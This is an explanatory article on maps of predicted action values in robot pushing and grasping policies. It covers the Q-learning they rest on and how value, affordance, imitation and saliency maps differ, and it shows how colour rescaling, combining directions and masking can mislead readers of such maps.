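# Reading maps of predicted action values in robot policies: what they show and where they mislead

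## How a camera image becomes a map of action values

A value map is an image in which each pixel holds a prediction of how much reward a robot will collect if it acts at that point in the scene. Suppose a red obstacle and a green one block a robot's way, and the map is bright on the red one. Does this mean that the robot will push the red obstacle, that pushing it would lead to reward, or that the robot has learned which obstacle can move?

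*ReLMoGen* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2020) includes a simulated task of this kind, in which colour is the only clue to which object moves. One version of its robot picked actions from value maps, a method that goes back to two slightly older systems. In Visual Pushing for Grasping (2018), an arm clears a cluttered table, and in Spatial Action Maps (2020), a small vehicle sweeps blocks into a corner. Both systems learn their predictions by reinforcement learning, so readers need some of its vocabulary to understand the numbers on the map.

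### Reward, return and Q-value

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, the program that controls the robot) learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number the designers choose to encourage or discourage certain events. The reward might be +1 for a successful grasp, or slightly negative for hitting a wall. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

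The latest reward alone is a poor guide, because a push that earns nothing now may make a grasp possible a moment later. The agent therefore aims for a high return: the sum of the rewards it collects from now on, with later rewards counted for less. Chau (2021), in *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping*, gives the standard definition, which for an agent at step *t* amounts to

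$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. A reward of 1 that lies two steps ahead adds 0.25 to the return if γ is 0.5, and 0.98 if γ is 0.99.

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. "Expected" means averaged over possible outcomes, since the same push doesn't always shift a block the same way. An agent with the true Q-values of the best possible policy could act perfectly by always taking the action with the highest Q-value. In practice the agent only has estimates, and a policy that always takes the action with the highest predicted Q-value is called greedy.

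To get the estimates, both systems use a form of Q-learning, a method that Watkins and Dayan described in 1992. After every action it corrects the old estimate:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\,\big]$$

The agent was in state *s*, took action *a*, received the reward *r* and is now in state *s′*, where *a′* stands for any action open to it. The bracket contains the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state, which is better informed than the old estimate. The updated estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the bracketed value, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the bracketed value.

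Suppose the current estimate for a push is 0.6. The push earns a reward of 0.5, and the best action available in the new state has a predicted value of 0.8. With γ at 0.5, the better-informed figure is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and with α at 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.63. The 0.8 is also an estimate, so a late reward affects the values predicted for earlier actions through a chain of estimates, one step at a time.

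A greedy agent would never learn that it had underrated an action, so both systems choose some actions at random during training. The table-clearing arm chooses randomly half the time at first and a tenth of the time by the end.

For a simple board game, a table could store one Q-value for every state and action. A camera hardly ever produces the same image twice, so a neural network has to replace the table. It takes the state as input and estimates the Q-values, and training nudges its weights in the direction of the update above. An ordinary deep Q-network outputs a short list of values, one for each of a few commands such as "turn left" or "step forward", but the two founding systems output an image instead.

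### Visual Pushing for Grasping

In *Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping with Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm had to pick toy blocks off a table. The blocks were often too close together for the gripper's fingers to fit between them, so the arm could push them to make room before grasping.

A camera on a fixed tripod records colour and depth. Software converts each recording into a cloud of points in space and projects the cloud along the direction of gravity to make a heightmap, a top-down picture of the table in which every pixel stores a colour and a height above the surface. The heightmap covers a square 44.8 cm on each side with 224 by 224 pixels, so each pixel represents a 2 mm by 2 mm column of space. Because the projection removes the slant of the camera's view, a centimetre of table spans the same number of pixels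 everywhere in the heightmap, and each pixel corresponds to one physical spot that the arm can aim for.

The robot acts on a chosen pixel by carrying out a motion primitive, a fixed movement at the corresponding point. In the push primitive, the pixel marks the start of a straight 10 cm stroke with the tip of the closed gripper. In the grasp primitive, it marks the midpoint between the two fingers, which reach 3 cm below that point and close.

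Zeng and colleagues represent the direction of the push and the angle of the grasp by rotating the heightmap. They feed the networks 16 versions, each turned 22.5 degrees further than the last. In each version, the networks evaluate only a push to the right and a grasp in one fixed orientation. A push to the right in a heightmap turned by 90 degrees is a push in another direction on the real table, so the 16 versions cover 16 directions.

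One network handles pushes and a second, built the same way, handles grasps. Each contains two towers of 121 layers, one for the colours and one for the heights. A few final layers combine the towers' outputs and enlarge the result to the size of the heightmap. Each pixel of the result is a predicted Q-value for the primitive at that pixel. Sixteen rotations and two networks produce 32 maps of 224 × 224 pixels, or 1,605,632 candidate actions. One pass through a network takes about 75 milliseconds, so the system can evaluate all the candidates within 2.5 seconds. It then finds the highest value across the 32 maps. The map containing that value determines the primitive and the angle, and the pixel determines the place. The arm executes that action before the camera takes a new picture.

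In training, a successful grasp earned a reward of 1 and a push that visibly changed the scene earned 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. Each attempt corrected the prediction only at the pixel where the arm had acted. Training produced a working policy in fewer than 2,000 attempts, or about five and a half hours of robot time.

A rival version that Zeng and colleagues built shows how much looking ahead matters. It has the same two networks, but they predict only whether a grasp will hold and whether a push will move anything, not what either makes possible later. In simulated tests with 30 scattered objects, the rival reached a completion rate of 54.5%, against 100% for the Q-learning version. Its grasp predictions stayed low in the clutter, so it tended to keep pushing until the objects left the workspace. In another test, the researchers removed the reward for pushing, so any value a push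 had came from the grasps it made possible. The Q-learning system still learned to push in ways that helped later grasps, and 70 to 80% of its grasps succeeded.

### Spatial Action Maps

In Visual Pushing for Grasping, a pixel marks where the gripper touches down. *Spatial Action Maps for Mobile Manipulation* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses the same form of map, but each pixel marks a place to drive to. The robot is a tracked vehicle about 10 cm long with a bulldozer-like blade on the front, and it has to push small cubes into a receptacle in the corner of a walled room. When it selects a pixel, it drives along the shortest known path around the fixed obstacles until its blade is at that spot, pushing any cubes in its way.

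Each pixel in the heatmap shows the predicted value of the whole trip that ends there. A patch of bare floor can therefore be bright because a cube lies between it and the robot, or because a long sweep along a wall ends there. The cube itself may be a worse destination than the floor behind it.

The input is also different. It is a stack of four 96-by-96-pixel images, all centred on the robot and turned so that the robot always faces the same way. The first is an overhead picture of the room, built up from a simulated forward-facing camera as the robot explores. The second marks the robot's position. The third stores the length of the shortest path from the robot to each pixel, and the fourth stores the length of the shortest path from each pixel to the receptacle. A single network turns these images into one map of the same size, which gives 9,216 possible destinations. The input needs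 no rotated copies because the path to the destination already determines the direction of travel.

The robot receives a reward of 1 for each cube it gets into the receptacle. It also receives smaller rewards for moving cubes closer to the receptacle, and small penalties for moving them away, colliding or standing still. The discount on future rewards depends on how far the robot drives in a step, so a long trip counts as a longer delay than a short one.

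Wu and colleagues trained the policy in simulation and then ran it on the physical robot, which on average delivered 8.4 of 10 cubes within 15 minutes and all 10 within half an hour. On their project page, they describe a behavior the robot learned without being taught: it first pushes cubes against a wall, then later uses the wall as a guide to push several to the destination together.

Xia and colleagues use pixels in each of these ways, for a robot with wheels and an arm. One set of maps covers a local floor plan and gives values for driving to each place. Another set covers the image from the head camera and gives values for pushing at each place with the arm. Each pixel has 12 possible directions, and the robot again takes the action with the highest value.

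### Why a convolutional network suits the task

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so each output pixel depends on a region of the input around it, called its receptive field. When each output pixel is the predicted Q-value of acting at that point, the value for a push at the corner of a block depends on the part of the image that shows the corner and its surroundings.

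When the network adjusts its filters after a push at one corner, its predictions also change at similar-looking corners all over the table. Zeng and colleagues credit this sharing of experience across places, and across angles through the rotated copies, for the small amount of training data they needed. *On Robot Grasp Learning Using Equivariant Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) went further by building the symmetry into the network, so that if the scene shifts or turns, the predicted grasps shift or turn with it. The robot learned to grasp from scratch with as few as 600 attempts, in under an hour and a half. It did not have to learn pushing too, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 2,000 attempts above, but it also suggests that sharing experience reduces the training data needed.

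Wu and colleagues chose their image size so that each output pixel draws on more than a quarter of the picture, always including the centre, where the robot is. A trip's value depends on where it begins, and a network limited to the area immediately around the destination would lack that information.

They also measured what the map contributes. They trained a nearly identical network whose output was a list of 18 turning angles, each followed by a 25 cm step. In the simplest room, this network delivered 1.38 of 10 cubes per episode, while the map-based policy delivered 9.91. But the map-based policy could also move farther in one action, since a pixel can send the robot right across the room. To help separate the two effects, they tested a variant that kept the map but let the robot move only 25 cm towards the best pixel before it chose again. In the hardest room, where a long divider leaves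 a narrow gap, the list of angles delivered 4.14 of 20 cubes, the variant with short steps 15.56 and the full system 18.23. Most of the improvement came with the map, and a smaller part with the longer trips.

### Where such maps are in use now

Later systems build directly on both designs. *OPG-Policy* (Ding, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses push and grasp maps with 16 rotations and a discount factor of 0.5, much as in the 2018 system, to dig a particular object out of a pile. It adds an estimate of the target's hidden outline to the input. It also changes the last step by using a small separate network, the coordinator, to choose between pushing and grasping based on the best push value, the best grasp value and some facts about the clutter. The average success rate in simulation was 82.7% with the coordinator and 77% when the choice was based only on the highest Q-value.

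In *Push Smarter, Not Harder*, Caro and Smith (2025) use a spatial action map to choose the destination and add a second learned model that plans the route whenever no box is in the way. They also changed the reward. The original rewards the progress of all boxes at once, and Caro and Smith observed that it led the robot to gather boxes in a corner and push them as a group, with long detours. Their version rewards only the movement of the box that moves furthest in a step and subtracts a small penalty for distance. In a laboratory room, their robot delivered an average of 8.0 of 10 boxes, compared with 3.2 for the original design. Each figure comes from only five trials, and part of the gap arose because real boxes rub against real walls more than the simulated ones did, which hinders a robot that tends to sweep along walls. *Bench-Push* (Zhong, Caro and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for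 pushing robots, includes Spatial Action Maps as a reference method for delivering boxes and clearing an area.

Handling cloth is another common use of these maps. In *Learning Efficient Robotic Garment Manipulation with Standardization* (2025), a network receives rotated and scaled copies of an image of a crumpled garment and produces one set of maps for flinging it and another for picking and placing it. A mask removes impossible actions, and the robot takes the action at the pixel with the highest remaining value. *Automated Action Generation based on Action Field for Robotic Garment Smoothing* (2025) describes the approach as widely adopted for garments and also mentions its use for knotting plastic bags. It criticizes the approach for the computation it requires, since every rotation and scale needs its own pass through the network, and for its coarse set of directions and distances,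 which may leave out the best action.

Some recent maps look like maps of predicted action values but contain other quantities. *Right-Side-Out* (2025), on turning garments the right way out, uses "action-value maps" whose highest-valued pixel is the target, but the training labels only mark spots or attempts as good or bad and don't include later reward. *Learning Object-Centric Spatial Reasoning for Sequential Manipulation in Cluttered Environments* (Eze, Julian and Crick, 2026) produces grasp heatmaps at 16 angles from a heightmap, using a network trained to imitate demonstrations.

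*SPAR* (Metha Ramesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers robots that must push boxes aside to get through. As in Spatial Action Maps, each prediction is tied to a location, but the locations are contact points around a box rather than pixels. The training targets for its "push action value map" come from searches in a simulator. A push is given 1 if it opens a passage at once, 0.5 if it allows a second push to open one, and 0 otherwise. A robot that acted directly on the predicted scores succeeded in 37 of 40 real trials, compared with 27 for a search that tried pushes in random order.

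*VG-GP* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf network to turn an overhead image of 224 by 224 pixels into a map labeled Q(u,v). Q stands for the quality of the grasp at that pixel and does not account for how that grasp affects the next one.

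## What a single value on the map means

As VG-GP shows, readers cannot tell from the label Q alone what a map's pixel values represent. Affordance maps, saliency maps and maps learned from demonstrations can all look like value maps when overlaid on a scene, but their numbers mean different things.

### What the number includes

Let *p* be a pixel and *a_p* the action at that pixel. The pixel's correct value is

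$$Q^{\pi}(s,a_p)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \;\big|\; s_t=s,\ a_t=a_p,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\big]$$

Here *s* is the current scene and π is the policy the robot follows after the first action. Q-learning is designed to estimate values for the best possible policy, so each number is the predicted value of taking one particular action now and then acting as well as possible.

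The correct value for a pixel depends on the reward rule, so two systems can correctly give the same pixel different values in the same scene. Suppose a pushing robot makes one sweep that moves three boxes one unit closer each to the receptacle. In Spatial Action Maps, the sweep earns 0.2 per unit for each box, or 0.6 in total. Under the revised rule of Caro and Smith, which counts only the box that moved furthest, it earns 0.2, minus 0.025 for each unit the robot drove. A reward can also combine several facets of a task, as Ewerton, Villamizar and colleagues (2023) point out, and the single number on the map doesn't separate them.

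A value on the map is usually not a probability. In Visual Pushing for Grasping, the reward for an action is at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.5, so the highest possible return is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. A value of 0.9 could represent a 90% chance of grasping the last object on the table, if the robot gets only one try. It could also represent a grasp that is certain to fail, if the next action has a value of 1.8.

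If values include future rewards, an action in a dark part of the map can have a value well above zero without achieving anything. An action that earns no reward and changes nothing leaves the robot in the same situation one step later, so its correct value is the discount factor γ times the value of the best available action. A pointless grasp at bare table therefore has half the value of the best action when γ is 0.5, and almost the same value when γ is 0.99.

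A value can equal a probability. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) includes a proof for attempts that end as soon as the robot reaches a goal or a failure. If the return is 1 for the goal and 0 for the failure, with no discount for delay, the expected return is the probability of reaching the goal first.

When future rewards are discounted, a value reflects both the chance of success and the delay before it. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Visual Affordances with Target-Orientated Deep Q-Network to Grasp Objects*, trained a robot to slide a flat box against a wall so that it could get a finger underneath. Only the final grasp earned a reward, and the discount factor was 0.9. A value of 0.81 could therefore mean either a grasp that is certain to succeed after two slides (0.9 × 0.9) or an immediate grasp with an 81% chance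 of success and no second try.

Values have different units under other reward rules. The value function in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), a model that learns robot tasks from experience, rates whole situations rather than actions at pixels. Each step before success gives a reward of −1, so a value of −40 means the robot should need about 40 more steps. A large penalty for failure keeps the values of failed attempts far below the rest. A reader needs the reward rule and the discount factor to convert any of these numbers into a physical outcome.

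### Affordance maps

An affordance map contains the predicted chance that an action succeeds at once. It leaves out all later reward.

*Robotic Pick-and-Place of Novel Objects in Clutter with Multi-Affordance Grasping* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2017) describes such maps for a robot that won the stowing task at the 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge. The robot could pick up an object in four ways, two with a suction cup and two with its fingers. For each way, a network gave every location a number between 0 and 1, and the robot took the action with the highest number. The networks learned from pictures of cluttered scenes in which people had marked good and bad places for suction and grasping. Each number therefore predicts how a person would mark the spot, and it matches the robot's real chance of success only as far as those people judged well.

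An action can succeed in this sense and still not be worth taking. *What can I do here?* (2020), a theoretical paper on affordances, assigns each action an intent, which is the outcome it should bring about. The affordance is the set of state-action pairs in which the real outcome comes close enough to the intent. An agent may be able to drink a cup of coffee, but the reward could be negative if it has to sleep soon. Likewise, a push that is certain to move a block can score high on an affordance map even if it jams the block into a corner.

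*Value Function Spaces* (2021) describes affordance prediction as a special case of value prediction. If a robot receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the discount factor is 0, the Q-value of an action is its chance of immediate success.

In *An Efficient Image-to-Image Translation HourGlass-based Architecture for Object Pushing Policy Learning*, Ewerton, Martínez-González and Odobez (2021) used two maps to choose how a simulated robot pushed objects off a table into a box. One network predicted whether a push would change the scene, and another predicted the push's Q-value. The program multiplied the two maps pixel by pixel, and the robot carried out the push with the highest product. It got an average of 8.96 out of 10 objects into the box with a discount factor of 0, and 8.00 with a discount factor of 0.4. Ewerton and colleagues had expected 0.4 to work better, and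 suggest that the task may not need long chains of pushes.

In the better version, the second map contained no future reward, but its pixel values still weren't chances of success. The reward was 10 for every object that fell into the box, plus a measure of how far the objects had moved towards it, so a pixel could correctly hold a value above 10.

The names in the literature don't follow these distinctions. In the abstract of his thesis, *Learning Visual Affordances for Robotic Manipulation* (2019), Zeng gives both "confidence scores" and "action-values" as examples of affordances. Liang and colleagues call their maps "visual affordance maps", although the numbers include discounted future reward. Their training method sets the value of every action outside the target object to 0, whatever reward it might lead to, so a dark pixel on a neighbouring block is not evidence that moving that block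 would be useless.

### A block against a wall

A calculation shows how far values and affordances can differ. A block lies against a wall, where a grasp has a 0.2 chance of success. A useful push moves the block into the open, where a grasp has a 0.9 chance of success. A useless push only slides it along the wall. A failed grasp changes nothing, pushes always work as described, and the robot can always push again. The return counts no rewards after the robot grasps the block. As in Visual Pushing for Grasping, a successful grasp earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.5. The results are the optimal values under these assumptions, not outputs of the trained system.

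Suppose first that pushes earn nothing. Once the block is in the open, the best action is to grasp it, and to try again after a failure. The value *G* of that grasp satisfies

$$G = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times G, \quad\text{so}\quad G \approx 0.947$$

The useful push leads to this situation one step later, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.947, or about 0.47. Grasping at the wall brings 0.2 on average, plus another chance if it fails, so it is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.474, or about 0.39. The useless push only delays the useful one, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.474, or about 0.24. The useful push has the highest value on the map, so a reader can see that pushing the block off the wall is the better plan.

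With the bonus of 0.5 for any push that changes the scene, a robot that only pushes collects 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which adds up to 1. Grasping the block in the open is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.95, so continuing to push is worth more than even the easy grasp. The best available value is therefore 1 wherever the block lies. Both pushes are worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.0, and the grasp at the wall is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.6. The useful push and the useless one would look the same even on a map without any error, so the bright pixel doesn't prove that the robot understands walls.

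The useful and useless pushes have exactly the same value because there is only one block. If a new block appeared against the wall after every successful grasp, the robot would lose future grasps by pushing forever, and the useful push would again be worth more. With a discount factor of 0.2 and no bonus, the later grasp is worth so little that the best action is to grasp the block while it is still against the wall.

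| Action | Chance of immediate success | Value without push bonus | Value with push bonus | With bonus, new block after each grasp | Without bonus, discount factor 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful push | 1 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.18 |
| Grasp at the wall | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Useless push | 1 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0.05 |

In the second column, a push counts as a success if it changes the scene. The alternative version of Visual Pushing for Grasping learned to rate pushes by this criterion. All the columns describe the same block and wall.

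### How the trained robots behaved

Zeng and colleagues compared their full system with two versions that used affordances: the rival that judged actions by their immediate effects, and one that could only grasp. They tested these systems in simulation on 30 randomly scattered objects and on 11 difficult scenes of three to six objects packed tightly together by hand. They also tested a short-sighted variant of the full system, with a discount factor of 0.2, on the difficult scenes.

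Completion is the average rate at which a system cleared the table without failing more than ten times in a row. Action efficiency is the number of objects divided by the number of actions, so unnecessary pushes lower it.

| System | Completion, random | Action efficiency, random | Completion, difficult | Grasp success, difficult | Action efficiency, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 60.9% | 82.7% | 77.2% | 60.1% |
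| Discount factor 0.2 | – | – | 79.1% | 74.3% | 53.7% |
| Immediate effects only | 54.5% | 47.7% | 48.2% | 59.0% | 46.4% |
| Grasping only | 90.9% | 55.8% | 40.6% | 51.7% | 51.7% |

In random clutter, an affordance-based robot was much worse at clearing the table when it could push as well as grasp. It probably kept pushing because it compared the chance that a push would change something with the chance that a grasp would hold. In the block example, those chances are 1 for both pushes and 0.2 for the grasp. Q-values put pushes and grasps on a common scale because both are measured in discounted reward.

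On the difficult scenes, where a robot often has to push before it can grasp anything, the competing method outperformed the grasping-only version, but the full system still did far better than both. The full system also did better on a real arm, completing 71.4% of its runs on seven difficult arrangements, compared with 42.9% for the grasping-only version.

The short-sighted variant improved faster early in training but finished slightly worse, mostly because it used more actions. This effect is smaller than the reversal in the last column of the block example might suggest, but the variant differed from the full system only in its discount factor, so pushes still earned their bonus. With the bonus and a discount factor of 0.2, the useful push in the example is worth 0.68 and the grasp at the wall 0.31, so the robot would still push first.

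The variant without the push bonus is more important for reading the map because its bright push pixels can only stand for predicted grasps, whereas part of the brightness in the standard system stands for the prediction that something will move. The variant learned more slowly than the standard system but finished only slightly behind it, with 70 to 80% of its grasps successful, so the bonus seems to have sped up learning without being necessary for it. Grasps made right after a push also succeeded more often as training went on.

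The push bonus can also make the robot less efficient. In *Learning Collaborative Pushing and Grasping Policies in Dense Clutter*, Tang, Corsaro and colleagues built a related system that rewards only successful grasps. When they put the push bonus back, grasp success stayed about the same but action efficiency fell significantly, which they attribute to redundant pushes. They also found that Visual Pushing for Grasping had an action efficiency of 50% or less in scenes with one or two objects, which means at least two actions per object. This fits the calculation for a single block, where continuing to push has a higher value than an easy grasp. However, comparing the two systems isolates the effect of the bonus less well than adding it to one system, because Tang and colleagues' robot can also grasp from more angles.

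Many later systems tie the push reward to grasping instead. According to *GAPG* (2026), methods that combine pushing and grasping typically use the Q-values of grasps as the reward for pushes. A bright push pixel in such a system is closer to a prediction that the push will help with grasping, but it also depends on a second set of estimates, the predicted grasp values.

### Maps learned from demonstrations

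Some maps label their scores Q even though the scores were not learned from rewards. *Transporter Networks* (Zeng, Florence et al., 2020) describes a network that learns to pick up and place objects from examples. From an overhead view of a table, the network gives each pixel a score, which the paper writes as Q and calls an "action-value function". The robot picks at the pixel with the highest score, just as it would with a value map.

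The difference lies in the training. A person or a script demonstrates the task, and the network learns to predict which pixel the demonstrator chose. To do this, it converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 over the whole image:

$$P(p)=\frac{e^{Q(p)}}{\sum_{p'} e^{Q(p')}}$$

Training raises the probability of the demonstrated pixel, which lowers the probabilities of the others. It uses no reward. Adding 100 to every score in the image leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single score has meaning only relative to the others. In a real value map, the same addition would make a poor scene look very promising.

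The probabilities also depend on how many good choices there are. If a demonstrator picks equally often from two identical blocks, each block gets half the probability. If the only good places to pick are 400 equally good pixels on a large block, each pixel gets 1/400. If a different map has only four such pixels, all on a small part, each gets 1/4. The small part looks brighter, though picking it up may be no easier and bring no more reward.

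How closely such a map tracks success depends on the demonstrator. In the simulated tests of Transporter Networks, a script chose at random among picks that would work, so high probabilities coincided with successful picks. If a person always lifted mugs by the handle, the network would learn to give the rim a low probability, even if the robot could lift the mug by the rim equally well. In the example of the block against the wall, a demonstrator who always makes the useful push first would produce a map with almost 1 for that push and almost 0 for everything else, including the grasp at the wall, which has a value of 0.39 in a value map.

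*Perceiver-Actor* (2022) extends the idea to three dimensions. Its network divides a cubic metre of space into a million small cubes and gives each one a score for moving the gripper there. The paper calls the result a "Q-function" but also states that the network learns from demonstrations "like a classifier". For comparison, the researchers retrained the network from C2FARM, an earlier reinforcement learning system, on demonstrations. The same architecture can thus produce values when trained by reinforcement learning and imitation scores when trained on demonstrations. A reader has to look up the training target to know which kind of score a map shows, because neither the network's design nor a picture of its output reveals it. *Large Pre-Trained Models for Bimanual Manipulation in 3D* (2025), on robots with two arms, also describes "Q-values" that a network learns from demonstrations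 and turns into probabilities.

*Action Map Policy* (2026) presents its method as pixel classification. It marks five points on the robot's gripper and predicts where each will appear in two camera images over the next 12 time steps. This produces 120 heatmaps, each with values that add up to 1. A bright pixel shows where a point on the gripper will probably be at a given time step if the robot moves as a demonstrator would. The training labels are blurred spots rather than single pixels, so even a confident prediction appears as a small blob. *Action Map Policy* suggests that reinforcement learning could later refine these distributions, which would introduce reward for the first time.

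A network can learn an actual value function from demonstrations if someone adds rewards to them. *To Err is Robotic* (2024) treats the last state of each demonstration as a success and gives it a different reward from all earlier states. A network then learns to predict the discounted sum of these rewards from each state onward. An imitation system could train on the same recordings, but this network predicts return.

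### Saliency maps

The maps above all assign numbers to possible actions. A saliency map assigns them to parts of the input, and it always belongs to one particular output. To make a simple one, a researcher chooses an action, such as the push with the highest predicted value, and calculates how much that value would change if each pixel of the camera image changed slightly:

$$S_{ij}=\left|\frac{\partial\, Q(s,a)}{\partial\, s_{ij}}\right|$$

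A large value at pixel (*i*, *j*) means that the prediction is sensitive to what the camera records there. It does not indicate whether the robot should act there.

The place where an action has a high value can be far from the pixels that the value depends on. In the task of Ewerton and colleagues, the best direction for pushing a cube depends on where the box is. A value map would be bright beside the cube, where the push begins. If the network has learned to use the box's position in the image, a saliency map for the same push could also be bright on the box, where a push would achieve nothing. In Spatial Action Maps, the high value of a patch of bare floor may depend mostly on the pixels that show a cube on the way there.

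A value map alone therefore doesn't show which features of the scene produced its numbers. When Zeng and colleagues retrained Visual Pushing for Grasping with only colour and no height information, final grasping performance fell by about 15%. Heights evidently help with the task as a whole, but this result doesn't identify which heights mattered for a particular push. A saliency map is meant to show this, but it needs its own tests before anyone relies on it.

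In the task with the red and green obstacles, the two kinds of map could look almost identical. The robot has to push the movable obstacle, and the clue it needs is that obstacle's colour. A bright patch there could mean that the network predicts a high value for a push, or that its prediction is sensitive to the colour.

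## How the picture is drawn and how that changes what is seen

To turn a network's predicted action values into a picture, someone has to decide which actions to score, where to place the scores on the image and which colour to give each number. Two people could use the same network and scene and draw maps that lead a reader to opposite conclusions.

### Where the values come from

Drawing the maps from Visual Pushing for Grasping and Spatial Action Maps takes little more than a colour scale, but the rotated push maps from Visual Pushing for Grasping must be turned back before they are drawn over the scene.

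Other robots use a critic, a learned function that scores one action at a time by predicting its value. *QT-Opt* (2018) describes a grasping system that works this way. To draw a map from a critic, a researcher has to sample many actions, score each one and colour the pixel where the action would take place. Even a coarse grid of 28 by 28 places, with 16 directions at each, requires 12,544 scores.

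The robot's own samples are a poor basis for a map. To choose an action, *QT-Opt* scores a random batch of actions, fits a bell curve to the best few, draws the next batch from that curve and repeats, so its samples cluster around the action it finally chooses and leave much of the scene blank. A regular grid covers the scene evenly, but the drawing software still has to interpolate between the grid points. *QT-Opt* notes that values may be high for reaching towards objects and low for the gaps between them. If two neighbouring objects each have a value of 0.8, the gap between them has a value of 0.1, and no sample lands in the gap, interpolation will colour the gap as 0.8 too.

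A critic can also score points in space. *HACMan* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) trained a robot to push, tilt and flip objects into a target position. Depth cameras record the scene as a cloud of points. A second learned function, the actor, proposes a motion for every point on the object, and the critic predicts the value of touching the object there and making that motion. The researchers colour each point by its value, and the robot touches the object at the point with the highest value.

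The colour therefore depends on the actor as well as the critic. If a push to the left at some point is worth 0.9 and a push to the right 0.2, but the actor proposes the push to the right, the map shows 0.2. A point can be dark because it is a bad place to push or because the actor proposed a bad push at a good place. The far side of the object has no colour because the cameras recorded no points there. The map also changes with the goal. For a hammer that had to turn by 180 degrees, both ends were bright, since a push at either end would start the turn.

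### Rescaling the colours

Many plotting programs stretch the colours over whatever range of values an image contains. If *Q_p* is the value at pixel *p*, its position on the colour scale is

$$c_p = \frac{Q_p - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum come from that one image. Values of 0, 5 and 10 become 0, 0.5 and 1. Values of 9.98, 10.00 and 10.02 also become 0, 0.5 and 1, so the two pictures are identical. In the first scene, the robot would lose everything by choosing the worst of the three actions. In the second, it would lose 0.4% of the return. The published maps of Xia and colleagues are normalised, and their caption gives no range.

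Rescaling also hides how high the values are overall. A scene where the best action is worth 0.3 can look as promising as one where the best action is worth 3. A single very high value can also darken the rest of the map. If three pixels have values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a fourth has 3.0, the first three all fall within the bottom 7% of the scale.

However, rescaling can reveal differences that a fixed scale would hide. When the discount factor is high, a useless action is worth nearly as much as the best one, so the correct values in a scene may all lie between, say, 9.9 and 10 unless some action does harm. On a fixed scale from 0 to 11, that range covers two or three of the 256 shades in an ordinary greyscale image, and the map would look blank. If the map is rescaled, a colour bar labelled with the minimum and maximum lets the reader judge the size of the differences. To compare several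 scenes, the reader also needs the same scale in every panel.

### Combining directions

With 16 push directions, each pixel has 16 values, but a picture can show only one colour per pixel. A common solution is to show the highest value.

Suppose that pushing right at pixel A has a predicted value of 0.9, and pushing in any of the other 15 directions has a value of −0.5 because it jams the block into a corner. At pixel B, every direction has a value of 0.8. A map of the highest value at each pixel shows A as slightly better than B, while a map of the averages shows −0.41 for A and 0.8 for B. The first map correctly shows where a greedy robot will act, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that A is a good place to push in any direction.

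An arrow at the brightest pixel solves only part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues draw arrows for the motion at one selected point, so the motions at the other points remain unknown. Separate panels show more. *Learning to Scaffold the Development of Robotic Manipulation Skills* (2019), on where to place a fixture that helps a robot with an insertion task, has one map for each of three fixture angles (−15, 0 and 15 degrees). *HACMan++* (2024) has several motion primitives and a separate map for each.

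A single panel can mislead in the opposite way. In Zeng and colleagues' overview figure, the push heatmap covers only pushes to the right, so a dark pixel may be an excellent place to push to the left.

The same problem occurs outside robotics. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-Based Scripts*, describe their heatmaps of Q-values as an "immediate and intuitive interpretation" of how their program fights battles. But each column combines the values for every way of dividing the army into a given number of groups. A bright cell could represent a tactic that works with all of these divisions or only some.

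### Masks

In *Learning Bifunctional Push-grasping Synergistic Strategy for Goal-agnostic and Goal-oriented Tasks*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2022) multiply their value maps by a mask, an image that is 1 on objects and 0 elsewhere. For pushes, they widen the mask so that a push can also begin just beside an object. When the robot has to fetch a particular object, they use a mask of that object alone.

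If the network predicts 1.2 for a patch of bare table and 0.7 for a block, the masked map shows 0 for the table and 0.7 for the block. The bright area falls on the block whatever the network has learned about tables. The robot chooses from the masked map, so the picture shows the choice accurately, but it is not evidence that the network can tell a block from a table. Zhou and colleagues also exclude background points when the robot chooses where to touch, and their pictures colour only the object.

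Masking an area by multiplying its values by 0 also causes a problem in systems with penalties. If every push on the block has a value of −2, the masked table has a value of 0 and becomes the brightest part of the picture. Leaving the masked area grey avoids this.

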